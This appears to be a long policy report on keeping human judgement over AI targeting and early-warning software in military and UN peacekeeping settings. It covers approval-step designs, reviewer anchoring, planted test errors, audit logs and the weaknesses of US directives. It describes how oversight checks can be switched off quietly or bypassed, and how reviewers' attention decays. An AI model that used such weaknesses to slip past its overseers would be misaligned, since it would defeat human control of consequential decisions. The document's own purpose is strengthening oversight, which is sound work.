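*Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations*, a 2025 paper in Security Nexus, a journal from a US defence department centre, found that the UN had no unified, binding policy on AI in peacekeeping. Existing requirements are scattered across texts with different purposes.

The broadest guidance is the set of ethical principles for AI that the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed in 2022. The principles call for human oversight, including the ability to override a system, and hold that as a rule organisations must not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A decision not to protect a village is surely a life-and-death decision. But the rule is not absolute, and each organisation has to work out how an officer with 17 alarms should apply it. Challenges Forum considers the principles part of a strong framework but describes the means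 of enforcing it, such as impact assessments and accountability mechanisms, as still "nascent".

The UN Department of Peace Operations' *DPO Standard Operating Procedure on the Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) sets "minimum standards for authorisation, accuracy, disclosure, and human review" for peacekeepers who create, edit or distribute pictures, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. It does not cover machine translation, although a translation error could send a patrol to the wrong place.

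The UN Department of Peace Operations states that the UN does not use technical intelligence to support "the kinetic targeting of individuals or groups", meaning physical attacks on them, "unless this is explicitly mentioned and tasked in the Mission mandate". In that case, the mission must also aim to mitigate civilian harm. The exception could matter, because in 2013 the Security Council authorised a brigade in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to carry out offensive operations against armed groups. The clause restricts what missions may do with intelligence but does not specify what a person must check before acting on a machine's analysis.

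The Special Committee, the UN forum where member states review all of peacekeeping, has gone no further. In March 2026 it asked UN officials to report on "the potential use of artificial intelligence, including its risks and opportunities". The request concerns the safety of mission personnel and does not mention warnings to civilians. The committee did ask missions to include civilian protection specialists in their planning, so that operational decisions take account of civilian protection. This would involve a competent person in planning, whatever software the mission uses.

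None of these texts presents human judgement over AI warnings as permanent. The technical guidelines are due for review in March 2032 "or as needed". The department only "strongly recommended" compliance with them, though it insists on strict compliance with the general principles of peacekeeping-intelligence. The United Nations committee regards its past recommendations as valid "unless they are superseded". Officials can also revise a departmental procedure, and the Security Council can change a mandate.

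The Council could write a requirement for human decision into each mission's mandate, which would be harder to ignore than a guideline. It seems poorly prepared to do so. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks and has not kept pace with the rest of the UN in using AI for peace operations. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. Any requirement would also last only as long as the mandate, which the Council often renews for a year at a time.

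### The 2026 review of peace operations

At their 2024 summit, UN member states asked for a review of all forms of peace operations. The Secretary-General submitted the review to the General Assembly and the Security Council on 20 August 2026 (United Nations Peace Operations, *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*). The review calls for a sharper focus on peacemaking, stronger partnerships with host states and more adaptable mandates, according to the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *This Week in DPPA* (2026).

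António Guterres presented the review six days later, in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. He mentioned AI only as a danger, in the form of autonomous weapons. He also asked member states to help close the missions' technology gaps, but did not discuss who should judge the output of the missions' own tools.

In parts of the speech that bear more directly on warnings, Guterres described slashed budgets, far fewer troops and police, and unclear mandates, and he called for clear chains of command. In the example of the 300 villages, cutting patrols from five to three would lower the best result in the table from 1.8 threatened villages to about 1.3, with the same model and phone calls. The review's proposals may not bring the patrols back. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may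 struggle to deliver for Africa* describes a chronic funding crisis and falling support from member states and host nations, and casts doubt on whether the UN can carry out the review's 15 priorities.

### Warnings that people did not act on

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of the UN force in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant in the ruling party's militia. The informant had described hidden weapons and an order to register the Tutsi in the capital, and he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons. Headquarters forbade the raid, judging that it would exceed his mandate, and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president, whose party had raised the militia. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people.

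The informant might have been lying, and officials in New York had recently seen peacekeepers die in Somalia during operations against an armed faction. Even so, Dallaire had a specific warning, a plan and several weeks, but lacked the authority to act. Because the mission depended on the host government's consent, headquarters also sent the warning to that government, even though the warning concerned it and sharing it clearly endangered the informant.

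Peacekeepers later failed in similar ways much closer to the violence. In June 2014 attackers killed at least 30 civilians in Mutarule, in the eastern Congo. Human Rights Watch found that UN peacekeepers a few kilometres away knew about the attack but did not intervene. In July 2016 government soldiers in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, attacked aid workers in a compound about a kilometre from a UN base. The victims called for help repeatedly, and from then on a better prediction would have added nothing. An independent investigation for the UN found that each contingent the mission asked declined to go, and attributed this to poor leadership and the lack of a unified command, among other things.

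In 2014, the UN's internal oversight office counted 507 incidents involving civilians in the Secretary-General's reports on missions from 2010 to 2013. Missions had reported an immediate response to only 101 of them, or 20 per cent. The office attributed the inaction partly to disagreements about the use of force among the Security Council and the countries that supply troops, and partly to contingents that took orders from home as well as from the mission. Some commanders also believed they had too few soldiers to intervene.

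That 20 per cent is not the share of warnings that missions acted on. Some attacks came without warning, and attacks that a patrol prevented do not appear in the count at all. It is still low enough to raise doubts about where the next improvement should come from. Suppose, for illustration, that a mission acts in time on one correct warning in five:

villages protected = attacks × share caught × share acted on = 3 × 80% × 20% = 0.48

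A model that caught every attack would raise the result to 0.6, while acting on two in five of the original model's warnings would raise it to 0.96. Faster analysis might help with both, since an earlier warning gives a commander more time to move. But it cannot resolve a disagreement between a mission and a contingent's government about whether soldiers should take the risk.

People made all of these decisions, some with good information and enough time, so requiring a human to decide would not have changed the outcome in Rwanda, Mutarule or Juba. For a mission, human control has to include a duty to respond to a credible warning, even if the response is a reasoned refusal. It also has to include a superior who asks for the reasons.

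Member states have begun to ask for something like this. The Special Committee wants consequences for poor performance, including records that affect the future deployments of senior leaders. According to the United Nations, a speaker at a Security Council meeting in September 2025 said that missions must harness AI "to assess the effectiveness of our responses". Software could do this fairly easily by matching each warning with the patrol that followed, if any. It would need a complete record of warnings, including phone calls from villages that no model had flagged.

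## Building human decisions into the system

An order, a software setting, or the system's architecture can require a person to judge targets or answer warnings. When the architecture requires it, the system cannot produce its result until the person has supplied something that the software cannot.

### One approval step, built three ways

Suppose a headquarters wants an officer to judge every target nomination before a strike order goes to a firing unit.

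The simplest method is a written rule. Standing orders require the officer's approval, and staff wait for it even though the software would let them send the strike order immediately.

A software permission disables the "send" button until someone with the right account clicks "approve". An administrator decides who has such an account and can switch the requirement off.

A built-in assessment makes the officer's judgement part of the order. She sees the evidence without the software's conclusion, records what she thinks the object is, who is near it and how sure she is, and signs the record with a personal digital key. The firing unit's equipment, which other people run, rejects any order that lacks a signed assessment of that target. Nobody at the headquarters can switch off this requirement, because neither the headquarters' system nor the firing unit's has a format for an order without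 an assessment.

| | Written rule | Software permission | Built-in assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The commander who issued it | An administrator, usually at a commander's request | The engineers of both systems and whoever approves new versions |
| How fast | Minutes | Minutes | Weeks or months |
| At what cost | A new order | A few clicks | Redesign, testing and installation at every unit |
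| Who would notice | Everyone who receives the new order | Perhaps nobody | Engineers, testers and every firing unit |

In a typical headquarters, a software permission that requires a human decision looks stronger than a written rule, since staff cannot forget it. But it may be easier to remove quietly, because a changed setting may go unnoticed, while some of the people who read a new order may object. An automatic message to an inspector outside the headquarters would be a simple fix, provided the administrator who changes the setting cannot also switch off the message.

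Only the built-in assessment is a fixed design constraint, because commanders cannot waive it during operations. But because it is software, a ministry can order a new version without the check and, in an emergency, perhaps install it within days. People can also bypass it. For example, a clerk can sign with the officer's key, or a commander can give the order by radio. How fixed the constraint is therefore depends on how many independent people would have to cooperate to change it, how long that would take, and who would find out in time to object.

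A system's use can also change while its checks stay the same. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and gained targeting functions as its operators experimented with it. An approval step for video labels would not cover a function that proposes targets. Machine learning models can also change after deployment, so Assaad and Dorsey doubt that a single legal review before a system enters service is enough.

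Buyers do not always check that the software lets a human make the decision. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies an American procedure for buying military software to a hypothetical targeting programme. It finds that the procedure has no set way to verify, before the programme enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

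If nobody can waive a check and the officer is dead or has lost her key, the firing unit cannot act even on a sound case. Designers therefore need to provide a substitute officer with a key, not a hidden bypass. In a peace mission, blocking every order until someone signs would usually be a mistake, because people can die during the delay. The mission's software could instead require users to record a decision and their reasons before closing a warning, and send any warning still open after an hour to a superior.

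### What an approval step secures

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats human authority as a property of the system's architecture and sets out four requirements. Staff must be able to reject the software's output without breaking the workflow. They must also be able to see which model, data and rules shaped that output. Ambiguous or grave cases must go automatically to a higher level, and no output may directly trigger the use of force.

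A system could meet all four even if the officer clicks "approve" without opening the file. Even the built-in assessment ensures only that somebody filled in and signed a form.

Hospitals have long had this problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards that required two nurses to sign for medicines. Because staff and time were short, the second check had become "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Two nurses still signed, but the second signature was weak evidence that anybody had checked the dose.

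Nobody has shown that military approval screens do better. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, calls meaningful human control a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It schedules testing of override and abort mechanisms, with real operators in realistic conditions, for 2029–2030.

### Finding the decisions that need a person

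Before designing an approval step, engineers have to know which decisions need human approval. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) offers methods for analysis, design and evaluation. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety, privacy or physical integrity. Under meaningful human control, people make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry out one that they made earlier.

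The analysis covers the technology, the setting and the moral risks. Engineers ask what data the system uses and how it learns. They work with military experts to write scenarios that show who decides what, when, with what information and under what time pressure, including cases where things go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians then work through the scenarios and look for points where values conflict. For targeting software, they would probably find a conflict in setting the threshold for flagging a launcher, which happens long before anyone considers a strike.

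For the design stage, van Diggelen and colleagues propose "team design patterns", reusable templates for dividing work between people and machines. In one pattern, a drone surveys an area alone until its supervisor notices civilians. The supervisor then decides whether to search thoroughly at low altitude or protect the civilians' privacy. In another, a person decides before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians. People have more time to think before a mission but better information during it. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want people to settle as much as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late adjustments.

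They also favour restricting some functions to certain settings. The naval gun Goalkeeper, for example, is allowed to fire by itself at incoming missiles only in open waters, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm.

In their pattern for decision support, a person performs a moral task together with software that compares courses of action or estimates civilian harm. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. A program that ranks targets influences which ones people attack. The definition can allow decision support only if some kinds of influence are acceptable, and engineers would need to know which.

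Evaluation uses three measures. The first is whether people feel in control, assessed through questionnaires and interviews. The second, "moral ability", is whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. The third is whether team members, looking back, find the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried some of these methods with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims. Several soldiers said that control mattered to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity. An early design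 exercise with eight people cannot show that the resulting design works, but the soldiers' complaint is a reason not to add approval steps wherever a system affects something important.

### Judging before the software does

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect features that might keep reviewers thinking. They write about supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, but most of the features also suit decision support. They advise combining several. Nordic Defence Sector reported that NATO's research group also found no universal solution.

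Software can require reviewers to record their own view before it shows them its answer. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, while eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them and could then revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent.

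On findings where experts seldom disagree, the radiologists who judged first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and slightly less often when it was right (94 against 96 per cent). The experiment was too small to establish these differences firmly, but they are what one would expect if judging first makes people less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings.

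Judging first took no measurable extra time, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who judged first rated the AI much lower for saving time, and found it useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. An army that adopts this feature should expect complaints about delay even if the work takes no longer.

When an officer and the software assess a strike separately, their answers are probably most useful where they differ. A headquarters could hold every strike on which they disagree until someone finds better evidence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) showed ophthalmologists related designs. One required doctors to write a justification, and in another the software offered an opposing answer after doctors entered their diagnosis.

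In targeting, a file usually reaches the officer only after the software has flagged something, so she can guess the software's assessment without seeing it. Mixing in files on ordinary buildings that the software did not flag would make her first judgement more independent, but adding one for every four nominations would increase her workload by a quarter. In a peace mission, the officer can make an independent first judgement in a few minutes by listing the villages that worry her most before she opens the model's ranking.

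### Sources, dates and uncertainty

An approver can check a claim only if they can open the image, message or report behind it and see when it was collected, not just when it entered the database. The changes to Maven after the Minab strike serve a similar purpose by flagging anomalies in old intelligence.

Displaying sources can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations and clickable sources influence trust, and that people rely on AI less when checking its answer takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. The system should therefore make checking easy by opening the relevant part of the image next to the claim. None of this research tested whether a visible date would lead an officer to reject an outdated file. If opening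 and reading the main source takes 30 seconds, doing so for 1,000 files adds a little over eight hours of work.

Showing users the AI's uncertainty has somewhat better support. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which a displayed confidence score also helped people calibrate their trust. It cites another, on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance, so the effect of reflection may depend on what people are given to reflect on.

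By choosing how the software displays uncertainty, designers also decide, to some extent, what reviewers will conclude. The AI in *Who Goes First?* added a red triangle to any finding it rated at least 60 per cent likely. Radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported 20 per cent of findings just below that threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same for both. Among radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answers, the share rose from 25 to 40 per cent.

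An officer can read a score in almost no time and use it to choose which files to examine for longer. But if 100 vehicles have the same score, she cannot tell from the score which of them are farm lorries.

### Limits on the load

Some professions cap how much one person may review. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes the US limits for technicians who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. They may screen no more than 100 slides in eight hours and no more than 12.5 an hour, which leaves almost five minutes for each. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 target files would take ten people an eight-hour day. Five minutes may be far too little for a target, so an army would have to set its own limit by measuring how accuracy falls as reviewers work faster.

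A cap works only if the files above it wait. If the software approves them automatically or passes them to someone less qualified, they still don't get a competent review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes that an action should go to a review queue only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, people should govern the action by limits set in advance. For most attacks, a headquarters can also delay the strike.

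Automation also creates pressure to raise the cap. Screeners generally accept higher counts when a computer has already examined the slides, because they have a smaller area to inspect. That is reasonable if the computer picks the right area, but nobody looks closely at the areas it left out.

Raw accuracy does not show how many reviewers a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the second's. The second system probably gave better signals about which answers were doubtful. The difference is 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, so armies should measure how much review a system needs before they decide how many people to assign.

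### A second reviewer who starts afresh

A second check adds little when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Hospital experience suggests that checks are rarely independent in practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90 per cent of required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

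In an independent medication check, the second nurse must compare the prepared medicine with the original order before hearing what the first nurse found. A second targeting reviewer would likewise start from the sensor data and local reports, preferably including a source the first reviewer had not seen, without knowing that anyone had approved the file. A full independent review roughly doubles the staff time.

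It is uncertain whether a second review is worth the effort. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking produced fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies reviewed had not established whether the checks were independent, so they provide little evidence about a well-designed second review.

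Second opinions can also make people reject good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested them on people who judged the sentiment of texts with an AI's help. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed both wrong and correct advice less often, and they took longer. In another experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion instead. Those who requested one relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only if the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Making a second reviewer available on request would take less work than reviewing everything twice, but an officer who has not noticed a problem has no reason to request a review.

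### Planted errors

To keep screeners alert when real bombs almost never appear, airports use software that inserts the image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. A targeting headquarters could similarly test its reviewers by planting a file in which a known clinic is labelled as a depot. The system must be designed so that a planted file cannot become a real order, whatever the reviewer does.

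Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases help people find rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback to a set of 250. For about half the students, the added displays were scattered through the set and all contained a T. For the rest, the added displays came in one block and half contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the added displays, with almost no increase in false alarms.

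The benefit was narrow, and in a later experiment with two possible targets it depended on how often the test cases contained the one people had recently seen. Eye tracking suggested that people had directed their attention towards that target's features rather than searching more items. Officers who practise on lorries mislabelled as launchers may therefore become no better at noticing schools. Planted cases would have to cover the errors that matter most and be updated as new errors appear.

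Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before people could answer. A minimum review time is therefore not enough by itself, because people can let the time pass without reviewing anything.

Test cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from a European airport. They found an artefact or an unrealistic scenario in 34 per cent, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe or lay openly on a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for images of bags. Screeners at the airport detected 88 per cent of its test threats, but an unrealistic image can raise the score of someone who would miss a real weapon.

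At the rate used in Becker and colleagues' experiment, tests add a fifth to the workload. A reviewer with 100 files at five minutes each would spend another 100 minutes on the tests. Fewer tests would take less time but might also help less.

### Logs and audits

An audit works only if the log shows what the reviewer knew. The log must record the software version, the evidence on the screen and its dates, the reviewer's own assessment, the time of each step and the reasons for the decision. Assaad and Dorsey want engineers to require auditability from the design stage, because a system cannot supply this information after a strike if it never recorded it.

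Reviewers often have to explain a rejection but not an approval, which makes approval the easier choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the reasons for both and auditing a sample of approvals to find any that reviewers gave without a real check. Recording a decision takes little time if the software does most of it, but writing a reason might take a minute per file, or nearly 17 hours for 1,000 files. Tired staff may paste the same sentence into each.

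The value of a sample depends on how common errors are. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer approves all the sound ones and 70 of the wrong ones. About 7 per cent of the approvals are then wrong, and a random sample of 50 will contain three or four errors. If only 19 of 999 approvals are wrong, the same sample will often contain none:

chance of finding no error = (980 ÷ 999)^50 ≈ 38%

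An audit of 50 files takes 25 hours at half an hour per file. The auditors also need better evidence than the reviewer had, or they will confirm the same false entry.

### The people who connect the parts

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for the people who fit AI into an organisation's existing systems and mediate between developers and users. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, but targeting software also needs integrators, whether military staff or contractors from the supplying firm. They typically connect the databases, arrange the screen, choose the default settings and set up the administrator accounts. This work does much to determine whether an approval step is real or nominal.

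Sound technology can fail when it is poorly integrated with the people who use it. In 1942 American codebreakers wanted to confirm that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that the island was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was running low on water. Müller and colleagues attribute such failures to how people used the code, including their repetition of codewords, and think better training and procedures would have helped.

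Integrators may see a weakness before anyone else but lack the power to fix it. Senior users can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are contractors, so they may keep quiet about risks. Users may also ask for the wrong thing. In 2003, users of some American military planning tools wanted one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer, more complex method. If an integrator gives a general only one number and a green button, the general may be satisfied but not see the evidence needed for the decision.

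Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from initial planning through data, documentation and feedback to emergency response. They also recommend mandatory induction training, organised discussions with users, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, and contract conditions that fit a safety-critical role. An integrator whose commander orders the removal of a check needs a right to refuse and someone outside the headquarters to tell, because training will not help in that situation. Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts.

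### Measuring whether control is weakening

A headquarters can meet every design requirement on the first day and still have inattentive reviewers six months later. Several measurements could reveal this change. Between them, Mitchell and colleagues and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* propose most of these measurements.

| Measurement | Possible sign of weaker control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
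| Override rate | It falls although the software is no more accurate | Better software also lowers it, and random rejections keep it up |
| Time per decision | It falls while approvals stay constant, or does not rise for complex files | Practice makes people faster, and an open file may have no reader |
| Evidence opened | Reviewers ask for no more of it when the stakes rise | People can open a source without reading it |
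| Planted errors caught | The share falls | Reviewers may recognise the tests |
| Disagreement before the AI's answer appears | It falls towards zero | The reviewer may have improved, or learned to guess the answer |
| Time needed to halt an action in a drill | It rises | Staff may know that a drill is coming |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an operator who never overrides software with a known error rate is not reviewing it. But frequent overrides do not prove that the review is good. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer rejects eight of the wrong ones and two sound ones, while another rejects ten at random, on average one wrong and nine sound. Both override 10 per cent of the recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts corrective overrides, made when the AI is wrong, separately from detrimental ones, made when it is right. *From Trust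 to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies the same standard to agreement, treating reliance as good when people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

In war, nobody knows at the time what the right decision is on most files. Headquarters can partly solve this by planting errors, since it knows the right answers to those, but an officer may catch the planted errors and still miss one that nobody thought to plant. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining rejection rates, reasons and review times with close examination of individual cases.

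Review time is just as ambiguous. The veterinary experiment excluded any image that stayed open for more than 15 minutes, on the assumption that the radiologist had taken a break. A headquarters that counted such gaps as careful review would overstate its average review time. It should compare review times for simple and complex files, and look at the shortest reviews as well as the mean.

People's own sense of control is, by itself, weak evidence that they have it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects with no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. The questionnaires in van Diggelen and colleagues' method could miss the same problem, so the measure of moral ability has to include a test of what people notice.

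Peace missions need different figures, because a count of rejected recommendations leaves out warnings the software never raised. A mission could count how many warnings came from people, how many of those concerned villages the model had not flagged, and how quickly someone answered them. Fewer such warnings might mean that the area is calmer, that contacts no longer trust the mission, or that staff have stopped recording anything not on the model's list.

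Any of these figures becomes less reliable once superiors reward officers for it. If a commander demands that officers reject at least 5 per cent of files, they can meet the target by rejecting the least important ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an organisation can reuse the data to judge the reviewers' performance. Officers who expect a penalty for slow reviews will rush their reviews.

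Measuring officers' performance protects human control only if poor results have consequences. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who score below the minimum at detecting planted threats must take remedial training and pass a test before they screen again. A targeting headquarters could likewise stop low-scoring officers from reviewing targets, but its commander would have to accept fewer approved targets until they returned.

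## How firmly law and military policy require human control

Laws, treaties and ministry directives are harder for a commander to change than a staffing decision, such as taking a low-scoring officer off target review, which the commander can reverse the next day. Several of them refer to human judgement or human control. But they were written mostly with autonomous weapons in mind, not software that advises, and many of the bodies that issued them kept the power to waive or rewrite the requirements.

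### The American directive

The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies, also lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

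"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American delegates told UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that people can exercise judgement through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each target. But in 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

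The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. The department's heads of policy and of research and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon that will select and attack targets by itself before developers start work on it. The heads of policy and of acquisition and the vice-chairman must then approve it before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode would probably qualify for that exemption. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

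Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the complete review before the 2023 revision. Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, became the Pentagon official in charge of the policy. He thought the policy had still committed the department to human judgement. The revision added a senior oversight group and clarified the wording, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy, and judged it an inadequate response to the risks.

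Outsiders can learn little about how strictly the department applies the review. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

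This section requires the department to report waivers but does not limit its power to grant them. If a new directive dropped the senior review, the department would have no waivers to report. An earlier act requires the secretary to notify the committees of changes to the directive itself, but that notice also comes after the fact, within 30 days of the change.

The directive sets no penalty for a breach and gives injured civilians no right to sue. Someone who fields a weapon without the required approvals has broken the department's own rules, and the department decides how to respond.

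### Where the directive stops

Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Maven does not itself fire weapons, so it appears to fall outside the directive. If target-finding software is part of a weapon but an operator still selects the individual target, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the senior review.

This leaves a gap in the case of the officer with 90 seconds. She formally selects the vehicle, and the missile she releases must allow for appropriate human judgement, but no senior official has to ask whether her software gives her enough evidence to tell a launcher from a lorry. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* makes a similar point about AI in general: the directive has detailed protocols for guided missiles and drones, but does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols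 for it.

As a remedy, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the most automated targeting software under the directive, but a program that leaves the decision to an officer could still fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

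Two Senate bills published by GovInfo, the US government's online document service, define autonomous weapon systems differently. One, a stand-alone bill, defines them as weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The other uses the more usual "select and engage". Because of the "or", the first definition would cover a weapon that finds targets alone and then waits for permission to fire. But both definitions begin with the words "weapon system", so neither clearly covers a separate program that only sends recommendations to a headquarters.

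### The orders of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

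Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it makes the directive less useful as a basis for design. If engineers build an approval step into a weapon to meet this year's text, the requirement may be dropped before they finish.

Unlike the directive, the memorandum applies to decision support. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require a person to judge a recommendation before a strike, so a headquarters could meet it by correcting the software after a mistaken one. Nguyen and Horowitz, in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than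 with external regulators. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

The memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024, together with its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, some of them in decision support. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, responsible staff. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

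These rules were more specific than anything in Directive 3000.09, but they lasted less than 20 months and may not have achieved much in that time. The rule on AI-based intelligence was formally still in force in spring 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated. If that report rested entirely on the chatbot's output, it probably broke the rule, but nobody has announced any consequences. Trump's memorandum ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, as well as a classified annex, and either could restore some of the rules.

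The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. It calls for AI agents that support decisions from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could in principle include a departmental rule that an officer must open the evidence before approving a target. Suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) took this order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

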